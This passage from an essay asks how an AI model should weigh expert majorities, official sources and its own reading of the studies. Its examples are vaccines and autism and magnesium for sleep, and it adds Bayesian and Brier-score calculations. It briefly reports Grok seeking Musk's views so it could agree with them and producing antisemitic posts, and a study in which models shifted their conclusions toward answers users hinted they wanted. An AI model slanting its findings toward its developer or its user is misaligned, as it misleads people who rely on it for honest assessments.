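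According to Scientific American's *Biomedical research*, Ioannidis objected that the five journals published more than ten times the usual share of randomized trials and systematic reviews, and that the p-values in abstracts give only part of the evidence. His later survey, *What Have We (Not) Learnt from Millions of Scientific Papers with P Values?* (2019), supports the second point. It reported that p-values of 0.05 were 11% more common than p-values of 0.001 or less in the full text of papers, but 41% less common in their abstracts. Researchers evidently put their most impressive numbers in the abstract. According to Lydersen and Langaas's *Different methods* (2021), Jager and Leek later accepted that 14% was probably optimistic but thought a rate above 50% unlikely, at least for well-planned studies.

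Little disagreement remains about how many significant results from clinical trials in top journals are false. Schimmack and Bartoš (2023), in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, addressed several of the criticisms of Jager and Leek and estimated that at most 13% were false, with a margin of 8% to 21%. Ioannidis's own figure for good trials implies 15%.

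The gap is much wider for observational studies. Jager and Leek estimate that 11% of findings in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* are false, while Ioannidis's assumptions imply 80% for large exploratory studies in epidemiology. Part of the reason is that the two figures cover different errors. If coffee drinkers smoke more than other people, a large study will find a strong link between coffee and lung cancer, with a tiny p-value, even if coffee is harmless. Jager and Leek's method would count that as a true discovery, so the 11% doesn't measure how often causal claims are right. Ioannidis mentions an analysis of the whole Swedish population that, taken at face value, would link three quarters of all classes of medication to cancer.

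Both sides came to doubt that a single figure for all research means much. Goodman and Greenland thought it better to ask about a field, a disease or a particular hypothesis. In *Is most published research really false?*, Leek and Jager (2016) concluded that the overall rate of false findings in medicine is unknown, although available estimates suggest that most published research is not false.

### Weighing a majority

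The same calculation works if we replace "a study found" with "most experts accept":

posterior odds = prior odds × P(majority endorses the claim if true) / P(majority endorses the claim if false)

Suppose that in each of two fields, a claim has an even chance of being true before anyone asks the experts. The percentages from here on are illustrative. In the strong field, the majority endorses 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 19, so a claim the majority endorses is true with probability 19/20, or 0.95. In the weak field, the majority endorses 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, the same rates as the single expert in Goldman's example, so the probability is again 0.67.

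A model that starts at even odds on a claim should agree with the majority in both fields, but less confidently in the weak one. It should conclude that the weak field's majority is probably wrong only if it had some other reason to put the claim's probability below one in three beforehand. Distrusting a field is therefore a poor reason to believe the opposite of what its experts say.

The prior matters in the strong field too. If a claim starts at odds of 1 to 10, the strong field's endorsement raises its probability to only 66%, about the same as the weak field's endorsement gives a claim that starts at even odds.

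Majorities in weak fields can also be more informative when they decline to endorse a claim than when they endorse it, because turning a claim down means more if researchers in the field accept nearly everything. In the weak field, the majority withholds endorsement from 20% of true claims and 60% of false ones, so a lack of endorsement divides the odds that a claim is true by 3, whereas endorsement only doubles them.

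In practice, nobody can directly observe how often a majority endorses false claims. A field's replication rate is easier to measure and closer to the probability that an accepted claim is true. If two in three accepted claims in a field hold up, 0.67 is a reasonable starting probability for a typical one. The likelihood ratio helps adjust that figure when a claim is more or less plausible than usual.

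A model that assigns 95% probability in both fields does badly in the weak one. It is right two times in three, with a squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025, and wrong one time in three, with a squared error of 0.95² = 0.9025. Its expected Brier score is 0.302, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always assigning 50%. Assigning 67% would give a score of 0.222.

Suppose a model gets equally many questions about endorsed claims from each field:

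| What the model says | Brier score, strong field | Brier score, weak field | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% in both fields | 0.048 | 0.302 | 0.175 |
| 81% in both fields | 0.067 | 0.243 | 0.155 |
| 95% in the strong field, 67% in the weak one | 0.048 | 0.222 | 0.135 |

The middle row shows a model that accounts for how reliable experts are on average but can't distinguish between fields. Its general caution recovers about half of the loss but makes it too cautious about the strong field.

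### Correcting for which claims people ask about

Even an accurate track record can mislead if the claims people ask about aren't typical of the field. Suppose 90% of the claims in a literature are settled, and the majority view is correct on 98% of them. The other 10% are unsettled, and the majority view is correct on 60% of those. Overall, the majority view is correct on 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.6 ≈ 94% of claims.

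Now suppose that people ask about each unsettled claim five times as often as about each settled one. The unsettled claims then count for 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the settled ones for 0.9, so the majority is right on

(0.9 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.6) / (0.9 + 0.5) = 84%

of the questions asked. The experts are exactly as good as before, but the rate of wrong answers has gone from about 6% to 16%. The result depends on how strongly people favour unsettled claims:

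| Questions per unsettled claim, for each question per settled claim | Share of questions about unsettled claims | How often the majority is right on questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 94% |
| 2 | 18% | 91% |
| 5 | 36% | 84% |
| 10 | 53% | 78% |

If people disproportionately ask about unsettled claims, an evaluation that draws claims at random from the literature will overstate how well a model that repeats the majority view performs in use.

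### When the correction disappears

The drop from 94% to 84% matters for a model that can't tell settled claims from unsettled ones. A model that can should assign a probability of 98% to settled claims and 60% to unsettled ones, however often people ask about each, because an increase in questions about magnesium, for example, doesn't change the results of the magnesium trials.

If such a model applied the correction anyway, it would count the same weakness twice, much as Goodman and Greenland accused Ioannidis of doing with gene studies. Suppose it recognised that the evidence on vaccines and autism was strong, but cut its confidence from 98% to 84% because people tend to ask about weakly supported claims. Its expected Brier score on similarly well-supported claims would double, from 0.020 to 0.039.

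In general, for a given strength of evidence:

odds that the majority is right, given that someone asked = odds that the majority is right × P(someone asks if it is right) / P(someone asks if it is wrong)

The correction disappears when the last ratio is 1. In that case, among claims with equally strong evidence, people are as likely to ask about a claim the majority gets right as one it gets wrong.

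Sometimes the fact that a person asks a question is evidence about the answer. A patient may ask whether a new drug causes rashes because she has just developed one, and her rash is evidence missing from the published trials. Suppose the majority is right on 60% of unsettled claims, and people ask twice as often when it is wrong. The probability that the majority is right on a claim someone asks about then falls to 43%. For settled claims, the same tendency would lower the probability only from 98% to 96%. But many people ask because they saw an advertisement or a headline, and their asking adds little evidence once a model has read the trials.

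Real models will be able to judge the strength of the evidence, but only imperfectly. Suppose a model classes 90% of settled claims and 20% of unsettled ones as settled. If people asked about all claims equally often, the majority would be right on 97% of the claims the model classes as settled and 80% of those it classes as unsettled. If people ask five times as often about unsettled claims, those figures fall to 94% and 67%. The model therefore still needs a correction, especially for claims it classes as unsettled.

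### Choosing the reference class

The main difficulty is deciding which group of claims to use as the track record. Magnesium for sleep belongs to nutrition, sleep medicine, supplements and small randomized trials, which may not be equally reliable. Even grouping by study design alone gives very different estimates. Under Ioannidis's assumptions, the chance that a positive finding is true is 85% for large, well-run trials, 41% for meta-analyses of small, inconclusive trials, and 23% for small early-phase trials. The middle category seems the best fit for magnesium, since the 17-minute result came from pooling two small trials, but the formula doesn't determine which category to use.

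A field's average track record hides differences within the field. *High-throughput analysis suggests differences in journal false discovery rate by subject area* examined more than 30,000 abstracts from 94 journals and estimated a higher false discovery rate in cancer journals than in general medical ones. The paper notes that these are averages and do not implicate every cancer journal. A model that discounted every cancer finding equally would underrate the large trials among them.

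Narrow classes fit the claim better but usually contain few tested cases. If researchers have retested ten claims about supplements and sleep, and six held up, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. One compromise is to start with the broad class's rate and move towards the narrow class's rate as cases accumulate. Suppose 40% of claims in the broad class hold up, and we treat that as equivalent to 4 successes in 10 earlier cases. If 8 of 10 claims in the narrow class hold up, the combined estimate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The choice of ten earlier cases is a judgement, but other people can see it and argue with it.

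Leek and Jager note that researchers mostly replicate papers that have attracted a lot of attention. Until someone audits random samples of a field's papers, as they suggest, the field's replication rate may be a better guide to its most famous claims than to its ordinary ones.

Wren (2005), in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, objected more basically that nobody knows the prior probabilities. He added that if most published findings are false, so are many of the studies Ioannidis cited. Ioannidis had already granted that the estimates would be "considerably subjective", but thought they were still useful for putting claims in context. They do seem useful as long as the answer doesn't change much across reasonable estimates. If it ranges from 23% to 85%, a model should report the range or look more closely at the studies.

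### A licence to dismiss unwelcome findings

Because the inputs are so uncertain, people can choose them to get the answer they want. If someone assumes 80% bias, even a study with 80% power multiplies the odds that a claim is true by only 1.2, so almost no evidence could change their mind.

A reply to Lydersen and Langaas's article cites the drug company Amgen, whose scientists could reproduce only 6 of 53 important cancer findings. The reply supposes that all 53 were false, in which case two or three would pass a retest by luck. It attributes the other successful retests to publication bias and suggests that perhaps everything published in the field is false, which it had assumed at the start.

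Few people apply this treatment to findings they like. Hilda Bastian, who wrote the Scientific American piece, thought people are fairly uncritical of results they like and nitpick the others. She called this the biggest bias we have to deal with.

The formula also gives no general reason to reject a consensus. It applies to positive findings, and for vaccines and autism, that was the 1998 paper on 12 children. The formula rates small studies of unlikely claims as the least reliable. Leek and Jager say that researchers rarely repeat a study many times unless the idea is highly controversial, and they give the claim about vaccines and autism as their example. Public controversy can therefore leave a question better tested than most.

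A language model could misuse the formula too, by favoring the answer its user wants. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, gave fourteen models simulated hospital-merger data with a known right answer. They then added hints about which result would be welcome, without changing the data. The models most likely to be right without the hints were often the ones whose conclusions shifted most with them. The formula also requires a model to choose a reference class, a prior and a level of bias, and a user's hopes could affect each of these choices. Developers could reduce the risk by having the model estimate a field's reliability before it learns which answer the user would prefer, and then use the same estimate for every claim from that field.

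## The view that a model should weigh the evidence itself

A field's track record is useful mainly to someone who can't read the studies. A person with no time to look up magnesium trials can do reasonably well by asking how often claims about supplements turn out to be true. A current model can find the trials and read them in full faster than a person can read one abstract. On the third view, a model that can do this should judge the studies on their merits and treat the majority's opinion as one more piece of evidence.

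Hardwig's and Huemer's arguments for deference are weaker for such a model, because they are about people who lack the experts' knowledge and time. Many people in a majority, like Skeptic's dentists, may also never have read the studies.

Weighing studies can also give a very different answer from counting them. Suppose ten trials test a supplement. Nine have 40 participants each and find an average effect of 0.4 (Cohen's *d*), while the tenth has 4,000 participants and finds 0.02. By a count of papers, the supplement wins nine to one. A common way to pool trials is to weight each by its precision, which is roughly proportional to the number of participants:

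(360 × 0.4 + 4,000 × 0.02) / 4,360 ≈ 0.05

The pooled effect is an eighth of the effect in the typical trial. A careful reader might trust the small trials even less than this difference suggests, because of publication bias.

### What Anthropic and xAI tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, version of January 21, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude. It asks Claude to have "calibrated uncertainty" based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. It also asks Claude not to convey more or less confidence than it has. One reason is that people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them as the systems become more capable and influential (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*).

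This wording allows Claude to disagree with an official body but doesn't encourage it to. Expert agreement still counts as evidence, though the instruction leaves open how much weight to give it. Someone as deferential as Lewis could accept this instruction, since he thinks a calibrated reasoner would nearly always end up close to the experts.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publishes the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, meaning the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that an update in May 2025 warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. In early July xAI told it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. A version from the middle of that month specified that the support should be empirical evidence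 and not anecdotes.

Read literally, xAI's July instructions have little to do with science. A newspaper's account of a trial isn't a subjective viewpoint, and most scientists would share the demand for empirical evidence. But xAI named a source to distrust and a kind of claim not to avoid, while Anthropic's wording does neither. If the evidence on a question is balanced, xAI's instructions give a model a reason to lean one way.

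Grok produced antisemitic posts soon after the July update, and PolitiFact attributed Grok's repeated problems of this kind to its training material and instructions. xAI found that when users asked "What do you think?", Grok searched for what xAI or Musk might have said so that it could agree with them. Willison (2025) reported that xAI then added the line "Responses must stem from your independent analysis". A model that appears to think for itself may therefore be deferring to its developer.

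These prompts date from mid-2025, and xAI changed them at least three times in about two months. The published text also didn't reliably match the text in use. Willison noticed that an instruction Grok's own account blamed for the antisemitic posts didn't appear in the published history.

### When an outsider can beat an institution

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) about when a person should expect to do better than the established view. He started from the stock market. If a share were obviously too cheap, traders would buy it until it wasn't, so an amateur who thinks they have spotted a bargain is probably mistaken. Most institutions have no such mechanism. Yudkowsky described three ways in which they can leave an obvious improvement undone:

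- The people who make the decisions don't gain from getting them right.
- The people who know better can't credibly pass on what they know.
- Everyone would be better off if all of them changed what they did, but nobody gains by changing alone.

One of Yudkowsky's examples was the Bank of Japan, which he believed was creating far too little money. He was drawing on several economists who said so, and he thought that the central bankers lost nothing personally by being wrong. A new governor loosened monetary policy in 2013, and Yudkowsky took Japan's subsequent growth as evidence that he was right. In another example, his wife had severe winter depression that an ordinary light box hadn't cured. He could find no study of much brighter light, so he filled their home with bulbs, and she improved. One person without a control group is weak evidence, but trying it cost little.

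The light bulb example matters for what a model should conclude when it finds no good studies. If researchers reliably tested every promising cheap treatment, a lack of studies would suggest that the treatment isn't promising. If they mostly test what someone can patent, a lack of studies is little evidence either way. Magnesium is cheap and nobody owns it, so the shortage of large trials is probably weak evidence against it. A model can only draw this distinction by thinking about the incentives in a field, which it can't learn from a count of papers or a replication rate.

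Yudkowsky thought someone might improve on a whole field's knowledge once or twice in a lifetime, after years of work, but could pick the right side of an existing dispute between experts much more often.

### Whether science is slow by design

A second argument is that scientists wait too long to agree, though for good reasons. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, compares science to a court. A judge tells the jury to ignore rumours about where the defendant was, even though a rumour is some evidence. Scientists likewise have strict norms about which evidence and arguments count, because everybody has biases and it is easier to check whether someone preregistered a study than whether they are honest. As a result, science reaches the truth later than an ideal reasoner would. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about eighty years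 before anything like a consensus emerged.

The delay comes from the high threshold for calling a claim established. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and each year researchers find one independent piece of evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The probability rises from 50% to 67% in the first year, then to 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. If scientists call a claim established only above 95%, they will say for four years that it isn't established. That is accurate, but someone who takes "not established" to mean "as likely false as true" will be badly wrong by the third year. A model that weighs the evidence can estimate the probability at 80% in the second year.

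Arrhenius is a less convincing example than he first appears. In 1900 Knut Ångström published measurements suggesting that carbon dioxide already absorbed nearly all the heat it could, so adding more would make little difference. The objection was mistaken, but most scientists accepted it for decades, and a good reasoner in 1900 might well have accepted it too. The example also has the same selection problem as the list of mavericks Scott Alexander checked, because we remember Arrhenius for being right.

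The blog gives a newer example of published research going out of date. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomized trial in which early-2025 AI tools seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. A second trial, using late-2025 tools, failed because participants dropped out or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI. For a while, a model that followed the published trial would have given people an outdated answer, although the reason the second trial failed was informative.

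*Planned Obsolescence* argues that if policymakers relaxed the norms, this would be much more likely to lead to vaccine bans and "other destructive crackpottery" than to thoughtful rules on AI.

### Why most people who disagree with a field are wrong

Lewis's question to dissenters, "How are you better?", is hard even for a good judge to answer, because a good judge who disagrees with a better one is usually wrong. Suppose a field's majority is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and a reader who assesses the studies independently is right on 80%. The reader is right and the majority wrong on 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of questions. The reverse happens on 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%. So when the two disagree, the reader is right only 31% of the time.

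In a weak field whose majority is right two times in three, the same reader is right in 67% of disagreements with the majority. The reader hasn't improved, so someone who has successfully overruled a weak field a few times could easily become too confident about overruling a strong one.

As with Huemer's two measuring devices, the reader's opinion is still useful in the strong field, even though it is less reliable than the majority's. The probability that the majority is right rises from 90% to 97% if the reader agrees and falls to 69% if the reader disagrees. A model that disagrees with the majority should therefore still give the majority's answer, but say that it is much less sure of it.

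Developers can also measure how often a model is right when it rejects expert opinion, by putting thousands of questions to it. This is hard to measure for a particular person, because each person rejects expert opinion only a few times.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

The US government gave models a real test of these rules when it changed its position on vaccines and autism. Until November 2025, the CDC's page said that research showed "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder" and cited a 2013 CDC study, according to HealthDay (2025). On November 19, the agency replaced it with a page saying that studies haven't ruled out a link with infant vaccines and that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim. The new page also says health authorities "ignored" studies supporting a link, ABC News reported.

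The CDC's page still has the old claim that vaccines do not cause autism as a heading, but a few lines later it states that the claim isn't evidence-based. Bloomberg Law's *CDC Breaks from Medical Consensus on Vaccine-Autism Link* reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had promised Senator Bill Cassidy during his confirmation that he wouldn't remove such language. A footnote on the page now gives that agreement as the reason the phrase remains.

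CDC officials told CBS News that political appointees had made the change without input from the relevant staff. The health department's spokesman, Andrew Nixon, said it reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science".

Medical bodies responded within a day. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, said in NPR's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) that researchers in seven countries had conducted more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, involving over 5.6 million people, and found no link. A coalition of medical, health and patient groups called the idea of a link outdated and disproven in a joint statement published by the American College of Physicians. Alison Singer, who runs the Autism Science Foundation, said in Goodman's *CDC website changed to include false claims that link autism and vaccines* (2025) that the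 new wording was a common tactic for casting doubt on vaccines.

The new wording was still on the page in July 2026, when the blogger Mary Pezzulo quoted it in *Let's Talk About the CDC's Warning on Vaccine Safety*. No set of studies can rule out a very small effect, so it is more useful to ask how large an effect they could have missed.

Hviid and colleagues (2019) followed 657,461 Danish children, about 1% of whom received an autism diagnosis. Children who had the MMR vaccine were diagnosed at 0.93 times the rate of those who hadn't (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). Even at the top of that range, the vaccine would add about two cases per 10,000 children.

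The CDC's sentence is about infant vaccines, while children usually get MMR after their first birthday. Erica Larson, a toxicologist who formally asked the government to correct the page, began her list of contrary studies with one about MMR, which doesn't fully answer the claim. Other studies address it more directly. Andersson and colleagues (2025) studied aluminium, an ingredient that several infant vaccines contain and critics often blame. They compared 1.2 million Danish children by how much aluminium they had received from vaccines by the age of two, and found no more autism among those who had received more.

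Research since the change hasn't supported the CDC's wording. In August 2026 President Trump ordered a reduction in recommended childhood vaccines and publicly blamed the shots for autism. KFF Health News' *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (2026) reported that Kennedy's research project had produced no evidence of a link after more than a year.

### A chatbot limited to official sources

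On September 29, 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot built partly with Grok and Google's Gemini. It is billed as answering only from official government sources, which is almost exactly one of the possible rules for how far a model should defer.

At first the rule worked rather well. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) found that the chatbot used Bureau of Labor Statistics figures to contradict Trump's claim that grocery prices had come way down. It also corrected his statement that the country required 72 "jabs" for children, using CDC material to explain that the agency provides guidance and that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections. The agencies compiled these records for other purposes, and the records don't change when a president says something different.

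The chatbot's answers were less stable than the records. It refused the grocery question that afternoon but was answering such questions again by the evening. *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on launch day the chatbot said official assessments hadn't found enough fraud to change the outcome of the 2020 election. The next day, it answered the same question by saying that it didn't provide political commentary. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that some users got answers and others were refused. It was unclear whether officials had changed the settings.

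Health questions are a harder test because Kennedy runs the agencies that the chatbot cites. The physician Céline Gounder asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects for CBS News, and reported in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that it got some right and some wrong. On autism, a chatbot that quotes the CDC accurately could give conflicting answers, depending on which line of the page it retrieves.

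On the day of the launch, Kennedy said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" and free them from "medical tyranny". This is roughly the argument for the third view. But a model that weighed the evidence on vaccines and autism would contradict him. His department had also called its new web page evidence-based. Since anyone can make that claim, it matters whether people can check how a model got from the studies to its answer.

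### How the three rules come apart

| Rule | Do vaccines cause autism? | Does magnesium help older adults sleep? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow official sources | The CDC says that studies haven't ruled it out; the WHO says there is no link | The US centre for complementary medicine says there is too little rigorous evidence to tell |
| Follow the literature | No | Yes, a little |
| Weigh the evidence | No; any effect would have to be too small for very large studies to detect | Perhaps; people fell asleep about 17 minutes sooner in two small trials, with low certainty |

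On vaccines, the US official source contradicts both the literature and the evidence. A model that learned from this to ignore agencies would do worse on magnesium, where the official source nearly matches the evidence and counting papers gives an overconfident answer.

Someone who wants to keep following official sources could consult several countries' agencies. Alycia Halladay of the Autism Science Foundation told KRDO that Britain, Canada, Mexico and peer countries in Europe had all stood by the statement that vaccines do not cause autism. Consulting those agencies would give the right answer here, and so would Vickers's rule of asking scientists instead of agencies. Hardwig would also let a layperson stop deferring to the CDC, given reports of political pressure. The case is therefore strong evidence against trusting a single government body, but little evidence against trusting scientists.

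The CDC changed its answer overnight although no new study had appeared. If a model's answer changed on the same day, the model was following the agency rather than the evidence.

### What the view needs to be true

The view requires models to judge studies better than a count of papers does. Whether they do is an empirical question, and a later section covers the measurements. Doing better than a count is only the minimum, because a count can treat a self-published document as equal to a national cohort study. Gounder's *What the CDC's Vaccine Language Shift Reveals About Pseudoscience* describes a self-published 82-page paper that the McCullough Foundation released a few weeks before the CDC changed its page.

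To justify overruling experts, a model needs to meet a higher standard. Let *m* be the probability that the majority is right, *c* the share of the majority's errors that the model catches, and *f* the share of the majority's correct answers that it wrongly rejects. When the model disagrees, it is more likely right than the majority only if

*c* / *f* > *m* / (1 − *m*)

| How often the majority is right | How many times larger *c* must be than *f* | Highest tolerable *f* if the model catches 60% of errors |
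|---|---|---|
| 67% | 2 | 30% |
| 90% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 98% | 49 | 1.2% |

The 80% reader described earlier has a ratio of 4, which is high enough for the weak field but not for the others. On a question like whether vaccines cause autism, a model would have to make almost no false objections before anyone should prefer its dissent to the consensus.

Catching errors is also harder than it looks when the model and the experts read the same papers. If several research teams left out their bad results, both will probably accept the published findings. A model is best at catching flaws that are visible in the text, such as a trial reporting only one favourable sub-score out of seven, or twenty papers relying on a single experiment. It can't examine unpublished data, and where data is missing, a field's replication rate may be a better guide to whether the findings are reliable than another careful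 reading.

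## The view that a model should report the range of opinion without a verdict

On the fourth view, when a model cannot tell whether the experts or its own reading of the studies is more likely to be wrong, it should describe who believes what and how strong the evidence is, and let the user draw the conclusion. Some people think it should do this even when it could make a good guess.

### Why a model might withhold its verdict

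The right conclusion can depend on who is asking. Suppose a model puts the chance that magnesium helps an older person sleep at 55%. If a real benefit would be worth ten times the cost and trouble of trying it, magnesium is worth trying at any chance above 10%. But someone with kidney disease may not be able to clear the extra magnesium, so 55% could be far too low to justify the risk. Either a plain "yes" or a plain "no" would be bad advice for one of these people, while "about 55%, from a few small trials" is useful to both.

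OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also gives human autonomy and intellectual freedom as reasons for its models not to act on their own view of what is good for society. This argument is more convincing for values than for facts. How many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate is an empirical question, but economists have no special authority on how many lost jobs would be acceptable in exchange for better pay.

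Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a test for answers on controversial topics. As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should say so. An answer that 90% of one side and 40% of the other call fair would fail. Stray points out that accuracy alone isn't enough, because a model can deceive people using only true facts. But the test would work badly for vaccines and autism if people who believe in a link approved only of answers that made the evidence look more evenly balanced than it is.

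Withholding a verdict also does little to help the many people who ask a chatbot because they can't weigh the evidence themselves. Hardwig's layperson, for example, would be no better able to judge relativity after reading a fair summary of both sides.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public rulebook, gave separate instructions for facts and values. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should use reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance, though it should say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

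If a topic has several perspectives, the model should give the strongest arguments for each and cover them in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". If there is no valid opposing perspective, it should answer plainly, without "false neutrality". A model that followed these rules would simply say that vaccines do not cause autism.

The rules are less clear about magnesium, because many people believe it helps with sleep but the evidence is weak. The Spec doesn't explain how to combine acceptance and evidence, or whether acceptance means acceptance by experts or by the public.

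Under the 2025 Spec, models were to be forthright about their uncertainty whenever it mattered to the user. The February 2025 version ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By this ranking, hedging makes a correct answer about vaccines worse, but it limits the damage if an answer about magnesium turns out to be wrong.

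OpenAI replaced the Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as organised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can now take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. In the 2025 version, one approved response to a user who insisted on a side was to flip an imaginary coin. OpenAI therefore seems a little more willing to let its models give a verdict.

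Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He mainly complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The flat Earth example had the same weakness, since a model needs much more help with a question that has only a partial answer from three small trials. OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

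### The executive order on "woke AI"

The US government set its own rules for the language models it buys. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order of July 23, 2025, lays down two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
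- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan and must not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

The order covers only federal purchases. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes a passage advising officials to be reluctant to regulate the functioning of models sold to private customers. ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) notes that the order allows exceptions for national security systems.

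In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the principles in its memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. They must write the two principles into contracts and obtain basic documents from the seller, including an acceptable use policy and a description of the model. Users must also have a way to report answers that break the principles. The memorandum mostly regulates paperwork rather than the content of particular answers.

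Neither document has a separate rule for settled facts. The first principle requires a true answer even if many people dislike it, so the order doesn't require a model to give both sides on vaccines. But the order doesn't specify who decides what is true or which information is reliable, and since November 2025 the government's own disease agency has contradicted the research on vaccines and autism.

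The boundary between facts and ideology is also unclear. The order lists "unconscious bias" among the concepts it associates with DEI. Whether people have unconscious biases, and whether tests of them predict behaviour, are empirical questions that researchers have studied extensively and disagree about. A model that reported this research accurately would satisfy the first principle, but an official could still object under the second. The government's own chatbot had a similar problem when it declined to discuss fraud in the 2020 election on the grounds that it didn't provide political commentary.

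The order is stricter than the 2025 Spec about hidden slants. OpenAI let a business that builds on its models instruct them to argue against affirmative action, and acknowledged that users might not know about the instruction. Under the order, a federal agency would probably have to require that users be able to find out about it.

### How the IPCC reports confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reports the state of knowledge more exactly. Its rules come from a 2010 guidance note by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues. A team of authors rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and separately rates the agreement as low, medium or high. The team can then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high.

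If the authors can also estimate a probability, they express it in fixed terms. "More likely than not" means above 50%, "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Confidence and probability are separate scales, so "high confidence" doesn't correspond to any percentage.

The IPCC's 2014 report on climate impacts estimated that about 2°C of additional warming would cost the world economy between 0.2% and 2% of income a year, with medium evidence and medium agreement. The estimate drew on about twenty years of studies, but these covered different parts of the economy, and many left out catastrophic changes. The report added that losses were more likely than not to exceed this range, with limited evidence and high agreement. Presumably few studies had measured the missing items, but most experts expected them to increase the losses.

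A reader therefore learned the estimate, how uncertain it was, and whether it was probably too high or too low. A survey of economists might have shown their agreement but not how little evidence supported it.

By 2022 there were many more studies, but the IPCC no longer gave a range. The new estimates varied so widely, and their methods were so hard to compare, that the IPCC could not identify a robust one. It added, with low confidence, that losses could be higher than the earlier estimates. Research had added evidence but reduced agreement, and a single score for "strength of consensus" would have hidden this.

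Even the IPCC gives verdicts when a finding is well established. The guidance note lets authors state such findings as facts, without any grade, and the 2021 report called it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. That report had 234 authors, who answered tens of thousands of review comments. A chatbot that answers a question about magnesium has to supply the grades itself, because no such panel exists. (A later section covers how well models reproduce the IPCC's own grades.)

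### Due weight on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers face a problem closer to a chatbot's, since they write about nearly everything and mostly aren't experts. Their neutrality policy requires an article to represent all significant views that reliable sources have published, each in proportion to its prominence in those sources, not its popularity with the public or the editors. Editors call this due weight.

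Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, suggested a practical test in 2003. If most people in a field hold a view, an editor should be able to find it easily in standard reference works. If a significant minority hold it, the editor should be able to name prominent supporters easily. A view that only a tiny minority hold does not belong in the encyclopedia, except perhaps in an article about the view itself. The article on the Earth therefore doesn't discuss modern belief in a flat Earth. Under Wikipedia's policy, editors should also state uncontested facts as facts, not attribute them to somebody as if they were opinions.

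Due weight is easier to apply than the IPCC's scale because editors don't have to judge the evidence. It is also more conservative, because Wales would have excluded a tiny minority's view, even if it were true and the editor could prove it, until it gained support in reliable sources.

Editors still have to decide which sources are reliable. For medical claims, Wikipedia prefers systematic reviews and the guidelines of national or international expert bodies to single studies. On magnesium, this would lead an editor to Mah and Pitre's review, which gave the evidence a low grade. On vaccines, editors had good reason to trust the CDC, a national expert body, until it rewrote its page.

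### Search tools that count papers

Some companies have automated this kind of report. Consensus, a search tool for academics, finds papers on a question and summarises them. For some questions it also displays a coloured bar, the Consensus Meter, which shows how many of the papers fall under "yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no".

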